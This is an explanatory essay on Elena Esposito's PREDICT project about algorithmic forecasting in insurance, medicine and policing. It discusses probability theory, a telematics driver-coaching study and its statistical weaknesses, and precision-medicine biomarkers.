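# PREDICT: Elena Esposito's research project on the social consequences of algorithmic forecasting

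## The project and its theory of prediction

PREDICT is a sociology research project on how algorithmic forecasting affects institutions that developed without it. Elena Esposito led it from Bielefeld University in Germany, with part of the work at the University of Bologna, where she is also a professor. For about three centuries, insurers, doctors and governments have worked mostly with averages and frequencies. Software now gives them scores for individual drivers, tumors or streets. Esposito and her collaborators studied how these scores affect arrangements that depend on nobody knowing the future.

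The European Research Council, which funds research for the European Union, paid for the project with an Advanced Grant, a type reserved for established researchers, from its 2018 call. The grant was worth 2,084,429 euros, according to Esposito's curriculum vitae. Bielefeld University, in *What happens when algorithms predict the future?* (2020), announced that the project would run for five years from the beginning of 2020, but the University of Bologna, in *The Future of Prediction*, dates it from 1 February 2020 to 31 January 2026, which is six years. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, still had no final report in March 2026. Its latest report, *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, covers the project only up to January 2023, so readers have to look for PREDICT's findings in its articles.

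Most of the researchers Bielefeld University lists as project members worked in one field. Alberto Cevolini, a sociologist of insurance at the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia, studied motor policies, and the mathematician Elena Morotti joined that work in 2021. Esposito worked on medicine with Dominik Hofmann, who had written a doctorate on law and impunity; Paola Angelini, an epidemiologist in the public health department of the Emilia-Romagna region; Sebastian Schneider, who came from robotics and intelligent systems; and Costanza Coloni, then a master's student in philosophy. Simon Egbert, co-author of a book on predictive policing, and Maximilian Heimstädt, who studies technology in organizations, worked on policing.

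Esposito starts from the idea that not knowing the future is useful as well as unpleasant. No household knows whether its house will burn, so every household has a reason to pay into a common fund. In *The Social Consequences of Algorithmic Forecast in Insurance, Medicine and Policing*, Esposito calls uncertainty "the one thing that we all share" and asks what happens to the institutions that depend on it once it is gone.

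The project links each field to one problem. In insurance, the problem is individualization, because the common fund may collapse if everyone pays only for their own predicted risk. In policing, it is bias, since arrest records may over-represent some groups and an algorithm that learns from those records may deepen the imbalance. In medicine, it is generalization, a term that has had two meanings. In the official objective, CORDIS's *Algorithmic prediction in insurance, medicine and policing*, it means the problem of combining algorithms with established statistical methods. Esposito told Bielefeld University that the problem was whether an algorithm that learned from some patients would work for others whose data differ. The two questions overlap, but a researcher could answer one without addressing the other.

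The project's scheme also has no separate dimension for power. Almada (2022), in *The future of prediction*, describes a talk Esposito gave at the European University Institute, where a listener pointed out that the insurance customer, the patient and the suspect all face a far more powerful organization. Esposito agreed that the cases were similar in this way, but thought their data and issues were too different to group them together.

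### The open future

*Can a Predicted Future Still Be an Open Future?* (Esposito, Hofmann and Coloni, 2024) sets out the theory at greatest length. It begins with a change in how Europeans thought about time, drawing on the German historian Reinhart Koselleck. As long as people expected the future to resemble the past, they could learn from history. Koselleck argued that from the second half of the eighteenth century, expectation separated from experience, and the past became a poor guide to the future.

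Niklas Luhmann, the Bielefeld sociologist who supervised Esposito's doctorate, explained the split by treating past and future as horizons of the present, which move as the observer moves. Each moment therefore has its own past and future, and people can already know that they will one day remember today differently from how they experience it now.

Aristotle's example of a sea battle shows the difference. For Aristotle, it is necessary that there either will or will not be a sea battle tomorrow, and people cannot tell today which it will be, though a god might know. In the modern view, there is nothing to know yet, because the battle depends on what admirals decide between now and then, and the practical question becomes whether to risk starting it. This is what Esposito and colleagues mean by an open future. It still has structures that limit what people can bring about, but not even a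 god can know it in advance.

People decide under such conditions largely by watching other people decide. Heinz von Foerster, one of the founders of cybernetics, distinguished observing the world (first-order observation) from observing how others observe it (second-order observation). A trader who follows prices learns how competitors and buyers see the market. Scientists read one another's publications, and politicians study public opinion to find out how they appear. Luhmann thought that modern society draws its stability from second-order observation. All these views could be different ("contingent" is his word), but they are consistent enough with one another for people to act on them.

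### Probability and its three troubles

Probability theory gave this mutual watching a common measure. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of an event at 37 percent. The event will either happen or not, so on Esposito and colleagues' reading, the percentage measures how much observers know now. Luhmann distinguished the "present future", which is the future as people picture it today, from the "future present", which is the state of affairs when the day comes. Probability is useful because it deals only with the present future. A merchant who insures a ship at a sensible premium has decided well whether or not the ship sinks, and colleagues will agree afterwards because the calculation was sound.

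This defense is hard to make after a climate disaster or a pandemic, because few people will accept that the event was improbable, and decision makers know that in advance. Esposito and colleagues see a growing demand, especially in environmental politics, for attention to the future that will actually happen. They think this is partly why algorithms have found an audience.

Performativity, the need for individualization, and opacity have also long been problems for probabilistic forecasts. Esposito and colleagues' main claim is that algorithmic prediction turns all three into resources. They attribute this change to how machine learning handles data. Statisticians draw a careful sample and test a model of how the data arose, whereas machine learning searches huge amounts of data that nobody selected for the purpose, looking for patterns whether or not people can make sense of them.

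Predictions can alter the events they concern. This effect, called performativity, has bothered social scientists at least since the sociologist Robert Merton wrote about it in the 1930s. A published poll, for example, can change the votes that the pollster wants to measure. This is a nuisance for the pollster, but an online shop can profit from the same effect. Its software shows a customer a product she will probably buy. If she buys it, the suggestion helped to produce the sale. If she ignores it, her refusal becomes new data that may improve the next suggestion. According to Esposito and colleagues, the goal of prediction has shifted from being true to having an effect.

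The shop is an easy case, though, because it registers every refusal, at least for the products it displayed, and its mistakes do little harm. Esposito and colleagues also mention crime prevention, where a forecast is useful if it helps police prevent the crime it predicted. The outcome then doesn't show whether the forecast was right. If no burglary follows, the patrol may have deterred the burglar, or nobody may have been coming. According to Almada, Esposito called this a crucial question and said that good prevention destroys the things by which one could judge it. Police can recover some of the evidence through an experiment in which they act on the forecasts in some districts and ignore them in similar ones. Without a comparison of this kind, forecasters can't learn from performativity, and it remains a problem for them.

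One complaint about statistics is that it describes populations rather than individuals. An average of 1.4 children per family describes no actual family, and a patient wants to know about her own case. Esposito and colleagues quote the data analyst Eric Siegel, who contrasts forecasting how many ice cream cones Nebraska will buy next month with software that predicts which Nebraskans will be holding one. They add that such results are local and provisional, since a forecast for another person means starting over, and they consider this a strength.

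The contrast with probability is too sharp here. Esposito told Bielefeld University that the older forecasts rest on frequencies in a representative group. In the 2024 article, the percentage expresses what observers know. These are different ideas of probability, and only the first requires a group. A forecast of a 30 percent chance of rain tomorrow is probabilistic, yet it concerns a single day. Forecasts for single cases are thus older than machine learning. Organizations can now produce more of them, in greater detail, and attach one to every customer at lower cost.

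Probabilistic forecasts and machine learning forecasts are opaque in different ways. People often misread percentages, so a probabilistic forecast may be obscure to the person who receives it. With machine learning, even the programmers may be unable to follow how the model reached its result. Esposito and colleagues admit that this is a problem for public acceptance but consider it an advantage for computation, because a model that nobody has to understand can be more accurate. That seems right but incomplete. The gain in accuracy comes from the freedom to use a complicated model, and opacity is a drawback of that freedom, which remains a problem when a patient or a defendant asks for reasons.

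### Oracles

Esposito finds the same three features in ancient divination, where they were considered virtues. Oracles were performative. Oedipus fulfilled the prophecy by trying to escape it, and people also performed rituals to avert a foretold fate. Predictions were also individual. A general asked whether to fight the next day, and a parent might ask an astrologer whether a child would have a big nose. And they were obscure, because a mortal who claimed to follow the gods' reasoning would have been guilty of hubris. Modern science marginalized divination from the eighteenth century on. In Esposito and colleagues' view, algorithmic prediction is closer to divination than to the probabilistic reasoning that replaced it.

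Esposito distinguishes algorithmic prediction from divination. *Omens and algorithms* (Kahn 2018) reports a lecture in which she said they differ in how they relate to the future. Diviners assumed that the future already existed and that the gods could see it, so their answers had to come true for divination to keep its standing. Algorithms have no access to such a future. Esposito called them "blind" about the future they produce, since they work from present data and need only be accurate.

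The comparison with divination helps explain why people act on advice they cannot check, but it is less useful for judging whether the advice is good. A diviner whose prophecy failed could blame the interpretation, whereas developers can compare thousands of scores with what happened later and count the errors. This measures the accuracy of the forecasts only as a group. A single score of 0.12 cannot be right or wrong by itself, because the event either happens or does not. Testing individualized forecasts therefore requires the kind of group statistic that algorithmic prediction is supposed to have left behind.

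### Where a personal score comes from

In the theory's boldest claim, Esposito and colleagues write that probabilities concern the present future, while algorithms "focus on the future present" and refer directly to the structures of the future itself. This would be a deep break with probability, but the way algorithmic forecasts are made gives the claim little support.

A program that scores drivers for their chance of an accident next year starts with records of past drivers. Each record contains a list of features x (age, mileage, braking habits) and an outcome y, which is 1 if the driver had an accident and 0 if not. From these records the program learns a function f such that f(x) is close to P(Y = 1 | X = x), the share of drivers with features x who had an accident. It then applies f to the features of a new customer, Anna, and gets, say, 0.12. This figure describes how often past drivers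 like Anna had accidents, since her own next year has not happened and is not in the data.

As the program gets more data about Anna, fewer drivers match her. Thousands may share two or three of her features, but perhaps nobody shares several hundred, so the program has to use the records of drivers who are similar. Nobody else then has exactly the same score, but it still comes from other people's histories. It also depends on which features are chosen. Anna might score 0.12 based on age and mileage, and 0.05 once braking is added. Neither number is more her real risk than the other, even if scores that include braking usually predict better.

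Esposito and colleagues come close to saying this when they discuss medicine. They write that algorithms do not know or recognize people, but combine traits that many patients share until the combination fits only one. By Almada's account, Esposito went further in her 2022 talk and spoke of prediction from a large amount of data about a single patient, with a sample size of one. That can work for events that recur, as with blood sugar, because the patient's own past contains earlier instances to learn from. It cannot work for a first tumor, since the patient's record contains no earlier one and the link between signs and disease has to come from other patients.

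Cevolini and Esposito, both members of the project, note in *From pool to profile* (2020) that machine learning, strictly speaking, only extracts patterns from data, and that the claim to predict individual futures belongs to predictive analytics, the commercial use of those patterns. Egbert, another member, argues in the abstract of *Predictive Analytics*, a 2023 handbook chapter, that any real reference to the future "comes about only through human interpretation" of the results. Bielefeld University reproduces the abstract. Someone has to assume that a pattern in last year's records will continue next year, and statisticians have always had to make the same assumption.

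Dekkers and Mulder (2020), in *When will individuals meet their personalized probabilities?*, doubt that there is an individual risk that a better algorithm could even approach. Perfect prediction of who will fall ill presupposes that individual risks exist in the relevant sense, and they argue that it will fail for pragmatic, epistemic, conceptual and ontological reasons. If they are right, better data would not remove the obstacle. The epidemiologist Ahlbom (2020), in *Epidemiology is about disease in populations*, found the argument convincing and took it as a reminder of what the discipline is for. Their argument is against certainty about single persons, which Esposito does not promise either, and a score can be useful without being anyone's true risk. Still, the argument rules out one defence of the claim, that personal scores are imperfect measurements of a fact about each person's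 future.

Esposito's statements about algorithmic prediction seem inconsistent. In the 2018 lecture, as Kahn reports it, she said algorithms could predict only a present future, which the later article assigns to probability. The article can also be read as making a weaker claim about algorithms. Esposito and colleagues often write of what algorithms "claim" to disclose. They quote enthusiasts such as the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who expects a "Master Algorithm" able to derive all knowledge from data, but remark that such claims seem implausible in a society with an open future. They end by adopting Luhmann's view that a forecast about an open future is provisional, and valuable for how quickly people can correct it.

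Read that way, Esposito and colleagues are close to one of their critics, the media scholar Sun-ha Hong. "Predictions without Futures" (Hong, 2022) also argues that the value of algorithmic prediction lies in something other than correct forecasts. Esposito and colleagues agree with Hong that prediction is a device for handling uncertainty, but disagree about what it does. In their summary, Hong thinks it accustoms people to believing that prediction is possible, however often events refute that belief. Esposito and colleagues think it supports decisions that people have to make now. Which view is right probably varies from one use to the next, and theory cannot settle it. That would require observing whether people decide differently, or better, when they have the forecast.

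The strong form of the theory, that algorithms give access to the future itself, should therefore be dropped. The remaining claim is that organizations now attach forecasts to individuals and act on them early, which may change what happens. The forecasts need not be certain, or even very good, for this to be true. At the 2022 talk, Esposito said that people already treat algorithms as predictors of the future, whether or not they have grounds to, and that the future then begins to look closed. In *Unpredictability* (2020), she had warned that forecasts can lead to pre-emptive policies that narrow future possibilities, and that even a correct forecast can be ineffective.

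In the project's last years, Esposito extended the argument to language models. She organized a conference at Columbia Business School on 29 May 2024 with the sociologist David Stark and Omar Besbes. Bielefeld University's announcement presents ChatGPT as a predictive machine because it predicts the most likely or most fitting continuation of a conversation. This differs from predicting a driver's risk of an accident, which will or will not occur, because the model itself supplies the next word and no later event can prove it wrong. Esposito's writings on these systems focus more on communication. In *Beyond Artificial Intelligence*, she argues that ChatGPT succeeds without understanding, by producing text from which users make information of their own. With Ole Pütz, she studied how it relies on humans to repair a conversation that has gone wrong, in an article that CORDIS, in *The Future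 of Prediction*, counts among the project's publications. "Answer Engines and Other Communication Partners" (2026), which Bielefeld University also lists, places language models in the history of media, after archives, catalogs and search engines. Esposito argues that a chatbot has become a communication partner itself, whereas these earlier media helped people reach other partners.

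## Insurance: scoring drivers and sharing risk

A hypothetical example shows how shared uncertainty benefits an insurer's customers. One hundred drivers could each lose 10,000 euros in the coming year. Eighty are careful and have a 2 percent chance of the loss, while the other twenty are riskier and have a 12 percent chance. The expected number of losses is 1.6 among the careful drivers and 2.4 among the riskier ones, for a total of four losses, or 40,000 euros. If all the drivers contribute equally to a common fund, each pays 400 euros, before the insurer's costs and profit.

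An insurer that can tell the two groups apart may charge each driver the expected cost for their group, 200 euros for a careful driver and 1,200 for a risky one. This practice, called segmentation, ends the subsidy from careful drivers to risky ones. The eighty careful drivers still share risk with one another, because one or two of them will probably lose 10,000 euros each and nobody knows who. Perfect foresight would end this sharing too, because drivers about to have an accident would have to pay the full 10,000 euros for their cover and the rest would need none, so nobody would have a reason to insure.

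Competition pushes insurers to segment, as *The Fairness of Machine Learning in Insurance* (2022) explains. If one company in the example charges everyone 400 euros, a rival can offer the careful drivers 250 and win all eighty. The first company keeps the twenty risky drivers, who pay 8,000 euros in total but are expected to cost it 24,000. This is adverse selection, in which an insurer ends up with too many bad risks for its price. It also happens when customers know more about their own risk than they tell the insurer, and the riskiest are the most eager to buy. Moral hazard, the other classic problem, begins after the sale, because a driver who knows the company will pay has less reason to be careful.

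### From pool to profile

In *From pool to profile*, which they called a provocation, Cevolini and Esposito considered what would happen if insurers divided customers so finely that each became a "segment of one". They feared that careful customers would refuse to share other people's costs. Those most in need of cover would then face premiums they could not afford, while those at low risk would pay almost nothing. Some low-risk customers might also buy the cheap policy and then start driving recklessly, making the forecast used to set their price wrong.

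Their claim that pricing each driver individually would almost automatically end risk pooling goes too far. Anna, whose score of 0.12 stands for a 12 percent chance of an accident, would owe 1,200 euros if her premium were based on her risk alone. She still would not know whether she was going to crash, and if she did, the insurer would still pay her out of other people's premiums. She would lose the subsidy from other drivers, which is serious if she can't afford 1,200 euros, particularly where the law requires her to have insurance. In *From Actuarial to Behavioural Valuation*, Cevolini and Esposito (2022) themselves later distinguished subsidizing from spreading risk, and concluded that telematics policies still depend mainly on spreading it.

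The 2020 article also raised the possibility that tracking would reverse an imbalance of information. Customers have always known things about their habits that insurers could not see, but an insurer with a continuous record of someone's driving may know more about it than the driver does. This would help insurers limit fraud and moral hazard.

The insurer would then also have to defend its idea of safe driving. Cevolini and Esposito imagine a mother who drives at night, on roads where drunk drivers often cause accidents, to bring her son home from a nightclub. A policy that marks down night driving would treat her as careless, although she made the trip to look after her son. Bakers, who drive to work at night, would be marked down if they used the device and would get no reward if they didn't.

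Cevolini and Esposito worry most that behavioral pricing could turn insurance into an "inhibitor of action". François Ewald, a French historian of insurance, had called insurance a "liberator of action", because people dare to start a business or make a journey when someone else will cover the damage. Cevolini and Esposito point to the American insurer Progressive, which advised customers with its Snapshot policy to "drive less overall". Motor liability insurance is an awkward case for this argument because it covers harm to other people. A driver who gives up a trip may lose an opportunity, but she also spares others some danger. The worry is more convincing for the baker, who would have to give up the job to avoid the trip.

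### How telematics policies work

Telematics policies record driving through a black box in the car or an app on the phone. Insurers began in the early 2000s by testing pay-as-you-drive policies, which set the price by distance. They assumed that people who drive less have fewer accidents, though critics replied that people who drive a lot also get better at it. Pay-how-you-drive policies add driving style, including speeding, hard braking and driving at night. Software turns the records into a score, which the customer can see in an app, often with a map of where she braked hard or broke the speed limit. Insurers use this feedback to get customers to drive better, which they call coaching. Many also offer vouchers, cashback on fuel or a discount at renewal.

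A no-claims bonus also encourages care, but it depends only on whether the customer has filed a claim. A coaching insurer monitors how each customer drives and tries to prevent accidents, which the project calls a proactive approach. In *Can Telematics Improve Driving Style?*, Cevolini, Morotti and colleagues (2025) describe a feedback loop in which driving produces information that is meant to change the driving. They reject the view that telematics simply reverses the old information asymmetry, a view close to what Cevolini and Esposito suggested in 2020.

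### What insurers do with the scores

The project's first eight interviews, between autumn 2020 and spring 2021, were with executives and an actuarial mathematician at Italian insurers and with heads of data analytics at international software firms. The company with the most telematics policies declined to take part. According to Cevolini and Esposito, the insurers set prices in two steps. They begin with ordinary actuarial variables, such as age, residence, type of car and past claims. A 40-year-old Milanese man with a Fiat Panda and no accidents on his record might belong to a segment with a 10 percent chance of a claim next year. The driving data then help the insurer work out which members of the segment are better or worse risks than the rest.

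One software provider argued that this second step is fairer than the first because it looks at what causes accidents, while age and address are only correlated with them. European law has pushed in a similar direction. In 2011 the European Court of Justice banned insurers from using gender in their prices, although women have fewer accidents. In Cevolini and Esposito's illustration, women who had paid 60 euros and men who had paid 100 now all pay 80, so women subsidize men. Driving data could let careful women recover some of that money. But the app in the 2025 telematics study lowers the score for time spent driving at night, in rush hour or on urban roads, however well the person drives, so the mother outside the nightclub would lose points.

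Customers seem to have cared mostly about the price. Italian law requires insurers that collect telematics data to give an entry discount, and one interviewee said it could reach 25 percent. Some customers were annoyed at renewal when their driving earned them a smaller discount. Another company gave up telematics policies because buyers never downloaded the app.

*Does Proactivity Affect Insurance Solidarity and Individual Responsibility?* (Cevolini and Esposito, 2025) adds twelve interviews, held from June 2023 to April 2024, with people at private insurers, public sickness funds and software firms. These also covered health and life insurance, where trackers count steps and hours of sleep. Insurers still based premiums on actuarial variables. They used a separate behavioral score to decide who received a reward, and low scorers generally paid no more than before. A software provider said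 insurers preferred to be "all carrot and no stick". In the first round, by contrast, Italian insurers said they were moving from a discount at renewal to a "price upon renewal" that factored in driving data. Both accounts may be accurate, since the second round covered more countries and kinds of insurance, but together they do not show a steady move toward personalized prices.

There is also little difference between missing a reward and paying a penalty. Suppose the insurer in the opening example charges everyone 400 euros and gives the eighty careful drivers 100 euros back, which reduces its income by 8,000 euros. If claims do not fall and it wants to keep its margin, it must raise the starting price to 480 euros. Careful drivers then pay 380 euros, while risky drivers pay 480, which is 80 more than before, even though the insurer has not imposed a penalty.

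Drivers can also face open penalties without having signed up for them. ESSEC Metalab, a research institute at a French business school, describes a driver named Dahl whose premium jumped for no reason he could see. He obtained a 258-page file from the data broker LexisNexis that recorded 640 trips in his Chevrolet over six months. General Motors had been sharing the data through the car's connected system.

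These findings mostly support *Personalization as a promise* (Barry and Charpentier, 2020), a review of a decade of publications on motor insurance. Cevolini and Esposito quote its conclusion that "nothing revolutionary has happened yet" and that insurers were using driving data to refine existing segments. The interviews add evidence from inside companies, which supports that conclusion for prices.

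Explanations for the slow change differ. The interviewees said insurers were reluctant to disturb actuarial methods that work. François and Voldoire (2022), in *The revolution that did not happen*, found that French insurers had experimented with telematics and concluded that it was not profitable, at least in the short and medium term. Moral objections mattered less. Charpentier and Vamparys (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Personalization of Insurance*, list eight obstacles, including customers' dislike of connected devices and the difficulty of explaining a price. If cost is the main obstacle, cheaper data could remove it, so insurers' present restraint is weak evidence of what they will do later.

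### Solidarity and blame

In their 2025 article on proactivity, Cevolini and Esposito nonetheless see a threat to solidarity, by which they mean a financial tie in which members of a pool pay for each other's accidents without knowing or caring about one another. They distinguish three forms of solidarity, borrowed from the Finnish scholars Turo-Kimmo Lehtonen and Jyri Liukko. In chance solidarity, people pay according to their risk, like the drivers who pay 200 or 1,200 euros, and luck decides who in each group needs the money. In the second form, everyone pays 400 euros, so the careful subsidize the risky. In the third, the rich also pay more than the poor.

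All three forms separate compensation from blame, which Cevolini and Esposito, following Ewald, consider a historical achievement. Before social insurance, an injured worker depended on his employer's kindness, and the employer could withdraw it if he thought the worker was at fault. Insurance also pays people who made mistakes. Coaching draws attention to those mistakes again, because insurers use it to tell each customer that her risk depends on what she does. Someone who has followed the advice for a year may ask why she should pay for a driver who ignored it. The same reasoning is harsher in health insurance, because income and education limit how people can live, and those with the fewest choices may need cover most.

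It is less clear how such resentment would damage the pool. As Cevolini and Esposito define it, solidarity works without fellow feeling, so a driver who resents her fellow customers still pays for their accidents. Her resentment would have to lead to something more, such as a move to a company that accepts only careful drivers or political support for steeper prices. Cevolini and Esposito concede that insurers could really make policyholders feel responsible only if scores affected the premium. They interviewed people who sell or run these policies, but no one who buys them. It is an open question whether coached drivers are less willing than other drivers to share costs. A survey of both groups could answer it.

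Cevolini and Esposito therefore disagree with Barry and Charpentier less than it seems. Barry and Charpentier ask whether insurers have changed how they set prices, and so far they mostly have not. Cevolini and Esposito ask how coaching might affect customers' ideas of fairness, which could change while prices stay the same. But if coaching has little effect on customers, its possible harms and benefits are both smaller.

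### A study of 498 drivers

The project tried to measure that effect in its telematics study. The reinsurer Swiss Re supplied the data and employs three of the study's six authors. The 498 drivers were new customers in a Western European country who joined over nine months from March 2022, and the observation period was 35 weeks. Their policy offered no financial reward, so any improvement would have to come from the feedback or from knowing they were being monitored.

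The phone app gave each trip four marks, for phone use, speeding, risky maneuvers and context, and combined them using weights the insurer had chosen. Cevolini and colleagues averaged the trips into a weekly score between 0 (poor) and 1 (excellent). They measured engagement by the time a driver spent in the app. The median was 12 seconds a week, and most drivers looked at the app only in the first weeks.

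They first compared each later week's score with the driver's first-week score and counted a rise of more than 0.05 as an improvement. Of 3,921 weekly scores, 1,390 (about 35 percent) were improvements, while 42 percent had fallen by more than 0.05. When they divided the two scores instead of subtracting them, the share of improvements dropped to about 30 percent.

To look for lasting change, they fitted a straight line to each driver's scores,

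s(i) = β₀ + β₁i,

where i is the number of weeks since the driver joined and β₁ is the average change per week. They kept only the 212 drivers with at least eight weeks of scores. A trend counted if its p-value was 0.20 or lower, meaning that random variation would produce a trend at least as strong no more than one time in five. They classed such a trend as rising or falling if it exceeded 0.005 a week, and otherwise as flat. They also sorted drivers into four groups by first-week score.

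| First-week score | Rising | Falling | Flat | No clear trend | All drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest group | 12 | 3 | 1 | 28 | 44 |
| Second | 8 | 10 | 4 | 35 | 57 |
| Third | 7 | 15 | 4 | 30 | 56 |
| Highest group | 3 | 14 | 3 | 35 | 55 |
| Total | 30 | 42 | 12 | 128 | 212 |

Thirty of the 212 drivers improved, or 14 percent, though the article prints 15.15. More drivers got worse than improved, and Cevolini and colleagues detected no long-term coaching effect on average. Among the weakest drivers, 12 of 44 improved, or 27 percent. The article says that most of this group improved, "12 out of 16", but it counts only the drivers who passed the test for a trend.

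Even this may overstate the effect. The authors used a significance threshold of 0.20 instead of the usual 0.05, which they defend as suitable for an exploratory study with few weeks per driver. At that threshold, about 42 of the 212 trends would have passed by chance if nobody's driving had changed. They found 84, so some are probably real. But chance produces improvements as often as declines, so it would account for up to 21 of the 30 improvements, or more if a driver's good and bad weeks tend to come in runs.

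Grouping drivers by their first week's score causes another problem, regression to the mean. A driver's weekly scores might vary between 0.4 and 0.8 even if her habits never change. If she scores 0.4 in her first week, she is placed in the lowest group and nearly every later week looks like progress. If she scores 0.8, she is placed in the highest group and seems to decline. The weekly results fit this pattern, with scores improving in 62 percent of later weeks in the lowest group and getting worse in 70 percent of those in the highest. Cevolini and colleagues explain the decline by saying that good drivers have little room to improve, which is surely part of the reason, but luck in the first week would produce the same pattern without any coaching.

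A control group would have helped with both problems. Some new customers could have driven with the app recording but the feedback switched off, so that any difference between the groups would have been due to the feedback. Without that comparison, the link with engagement is also hard to interpret. In the two lowest groups, drivers spent more time in the app around the weeks when their scores were up. The app may have helped them, or people may open an app more often when their scores are up. The drivers with the best first-week scores, who had the least to learn, used it most. In the abstract of a preprint dated July 2024, Cevolini and colleagues stated that engagement and improvement were correlated, but in the published abstract they say only that they investigated whether the two were correlated.

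The authors stress that the lack of a reward also limits the result, because most such policies offer one. In a Dutch experiment they review, discounts reduced speeding among young drivers, but it rose again when the discounts stopped. *One Feedback System Does Not Fit All* (2026) cites several field studies, including a randomized trial with financial incentives, as evidence that telematics feedback can change measured driving. The Swiss Re data are therefore weak evidence against coaching in general, though they do show that an app alone may not hold people's attention. Cevolini and colleagues consider rewarding people for using the app, but warn that customers might learn to improve their score instead of their driving. For example, a father who is late taking his children to school could switch off his phone, then turn it on again for the calm drive to work.

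### Driving while monitored

*The Role of Monitoring Effect in Risk Classification* (Lee, Li and Liu, 2025) has a stronger design, a year-long randomized field experiment by an insurance company and a large Asian car rental firm. Drivers braked and accelerated less harshly when a device was monitoring them. For most of them, part of the improvement lasted after the device was off, though some then drove more dangerously than before. The experiment shows that monitoring can change driving, which the Swiss Re data could not establish. It doesn't show that advice in an app works, since being watched may have been enough to change how people drove.

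The monitoring effect also makes the score less accurate. Riskier drivers changed their behavior more under monitoring, so the data made them look more like careful ones. In a hypothetical example, a careful driver who normally brakes hard four times in 100 kilometers might cut this to three, while a reckless one might go from twelve to four. The insurer sees only the three and the four, and treats the drivers as similar risks. Lee and colleagues calculate that a company that knows about the monitoring effect but ignores that riskier drivers change more can more than double its rate of misclassified drivers, and may do worse than if it used ordinary customer profiles. They suggest pilot studies to estimate the effect and correct for it.

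The insurer's advantage in information is therefore smaller than *From pool to profile* suggested, at least where tracking is temporary, because a reckless driver still knows how she drives when she isn't being tracked. If tracking were permanent, and the customer could never switch the device off, the insurer would pay only for accidents that happened under observation, and the score would be based on the driving that is insured.

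## Medicine: forecasts for a single patient

Doctors treat one patient at a time, but most of what they know about treatments comes from groups. Suppose researchers give a new cancer drug to 1,000 patients and the tumor shrinks in 140 of them, or 14 percent. The drug may have worked in 50 of the 100 patients whose tumors have a certain mutation, but in only 90 of the other 900. A doctor who tests a patient for the mutation can then estimate the chance of success at 50 percent if the patient has it and 10 percent if not.

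Precision medicine uses such differences, mostly genetic, to choose treatments. It spread as sequencing became cheap. Esposito and colleagues note that sequencing a full human genome cost more than ten million dollars in 2006 and less than a thousand in 2021. The project's problem of generalization arises here because, according to CORDIS, established medical methods address large populations.

Doctors have argued for two centuries about whether to apply statistics to single patients. When Pierre Louis and Jean-Baptiste Bouillaud proposed a "numerical method" for medicine in the early nineteenth century, critics objected that it would turn medicine into a lottery. Epidemiologists and drug researchers adopted statistics, but clinicians still regarded their own work as an art of judging single cases.

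Precision medicine still depends on statistics, just as Anna's score depended on the records of other drivers. Hofmann points out in *Prädiktion in der Präzisionsmedizin*, a conference paper from the project, that more data and better algorithms only make the patient's statistical group smaller. In the example above, dividing patients by the mutation replaces one average with two, and an average is less certain when the group is smaller.

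### From a mutation to a drug

Clara, a hypothetical patient, has advanced breast cancer, and her first treatment has failed. A laboratory sequences DNA from her tumor in short pieces. Software fits the pieces together, compares the result with a reference genome and lists the differences, called variants. Everyone has many variants, so other programs estimate how likely each one is to cause disease. They flag a mutation in Clara's BRCA1, a gene that helps cells repair damaged DNA.

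The mutation is a biomarker, a measurable sign of a disease or of how a patient will respond to treatment. Doctors can use the same biomarker to answer different questions. In a healthy woman, a BRCA1 mutation indicates a raised risk of breast cancer. In a cancer patient, it can be prognostic, meaning it helps forecast the course of the disease, such as whether the cancer will return. It can also be predictive, because it identifies patients who may benefit from PARP inhibitors. These drugs block another way that cells repair DNA, and a tumor cell that has lost both ways may die.

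A prognostic biomarker helps estimate p₀, the chance that the cancer stays under control for a year if the patient gets the usual treatment. If she takes the drug instead, that chance is p₁, and a predictive biomarker helps estimate the difference, p₁ − p₀. If p₀ is 0.20 for everyone, while p₁ is 0.50 for women with the mutation and 0.25 for the rest, the mutation is useless for prognosis under the usual treatment but very useful for deciding whether to give the drug.

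Oncologists call a genetic finding actionable if it is probably harmful and a treatment is available for it. In the ranking Esposito and colleagues describe, Tier 1A covers mutations that an approved drug acts on, and Tier 1B covers those for which the drug is still experimental. Tier 2 covers mutations for which drugs act on other molecules in the same biological pathway, and Tier 3 covers mutations of unknown significance. If regulators have approved a PARP inhibitor for Clara's kind of cancer, her mutation is in Tier 1A. A panel of specialists called a molecular tumor board may then recommend the drug, and Clara and her doctor decide whether to use it.

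### Is Clara's future still open?

Esposito and colleagues answer yes to the question in their title. Clara's future remains unknowable because it depends on a treatment that nobody has chosen yet, and the forecast helps with that choice. They write that a predictive biomarker indicates "what can be made to happen".

That seems right, but algorithms have little to do with it. A randomized trial gives doctors the same kind of forecast, one for patients who take the drug and one for patients who don't. Any forecast that depends on a decision leaves that decision open, whether or not an algorithm produced it. The answer is also less comforting for patients who have nothing to decide. Esposito and colleagues contrast precision medicine with Elias Canetti's play *The Numbered*, whose characters are named after the age at which they will die. But in *Molecular tumor board in advanced sarcoma*,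 a study of cases that one board discussed between 2017 and 2023, 54 of the 125 patients received no treatment recommendation from their molecular analysis. Doctors can still give such patients a prognosis, but not a targeted drug that might change it.

Esposito and colleagues also argue that probability measures uncertainty that reflects the observer's ignorance, and that actionability replaces this uncertainty with tiers of clinical certainty. But the tiers reflect ignorance too, because they summarize what doctors know now, much as a probability does. A mutation can move from Tier 3 to Tier 1 because of a successful trial, while nothing in the patient's tumor has changed. According to *Lessons learned*, a report on the first thousand patients of a Munich board, the board's members grade recommendations partly by level of evidence.

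The forecast intervenes in the future in one clear sense, because it leads to a treatment that Clara would not otherwise get. If her prognosis under the usual treatment is bad, the drug may keep it from coming true. But taking the drug only tests the forecast that she will respond to it, and doesn't make that forecast true. Hofmann's claims about performativity are more cautious than those in the joint article. Hofmann argues that when patients are already seriously ill, it is usually too late for a change in their own behavior to matter, so a prophecy can fulfill or defeat itself only through what doctors do. This can harm patients. If doctors withhold a drug because they expect it to fail, the patient's decline will seem to confirm their pessimism.

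### Learning from the outcome

Clara's result can enter a database and change the estimate of p₁ for the next patient with her mutation. Esposito and colleagues quote the sociologist Michel Callon on this reversal of the usual order: "we intervene in order to know". But her result contains no information about p₀, since nobody sees how she would have done on the usual treatment. If everyone with the mutation gets the drug, the database will not show how much the drug helped, however many outcomes it contains.

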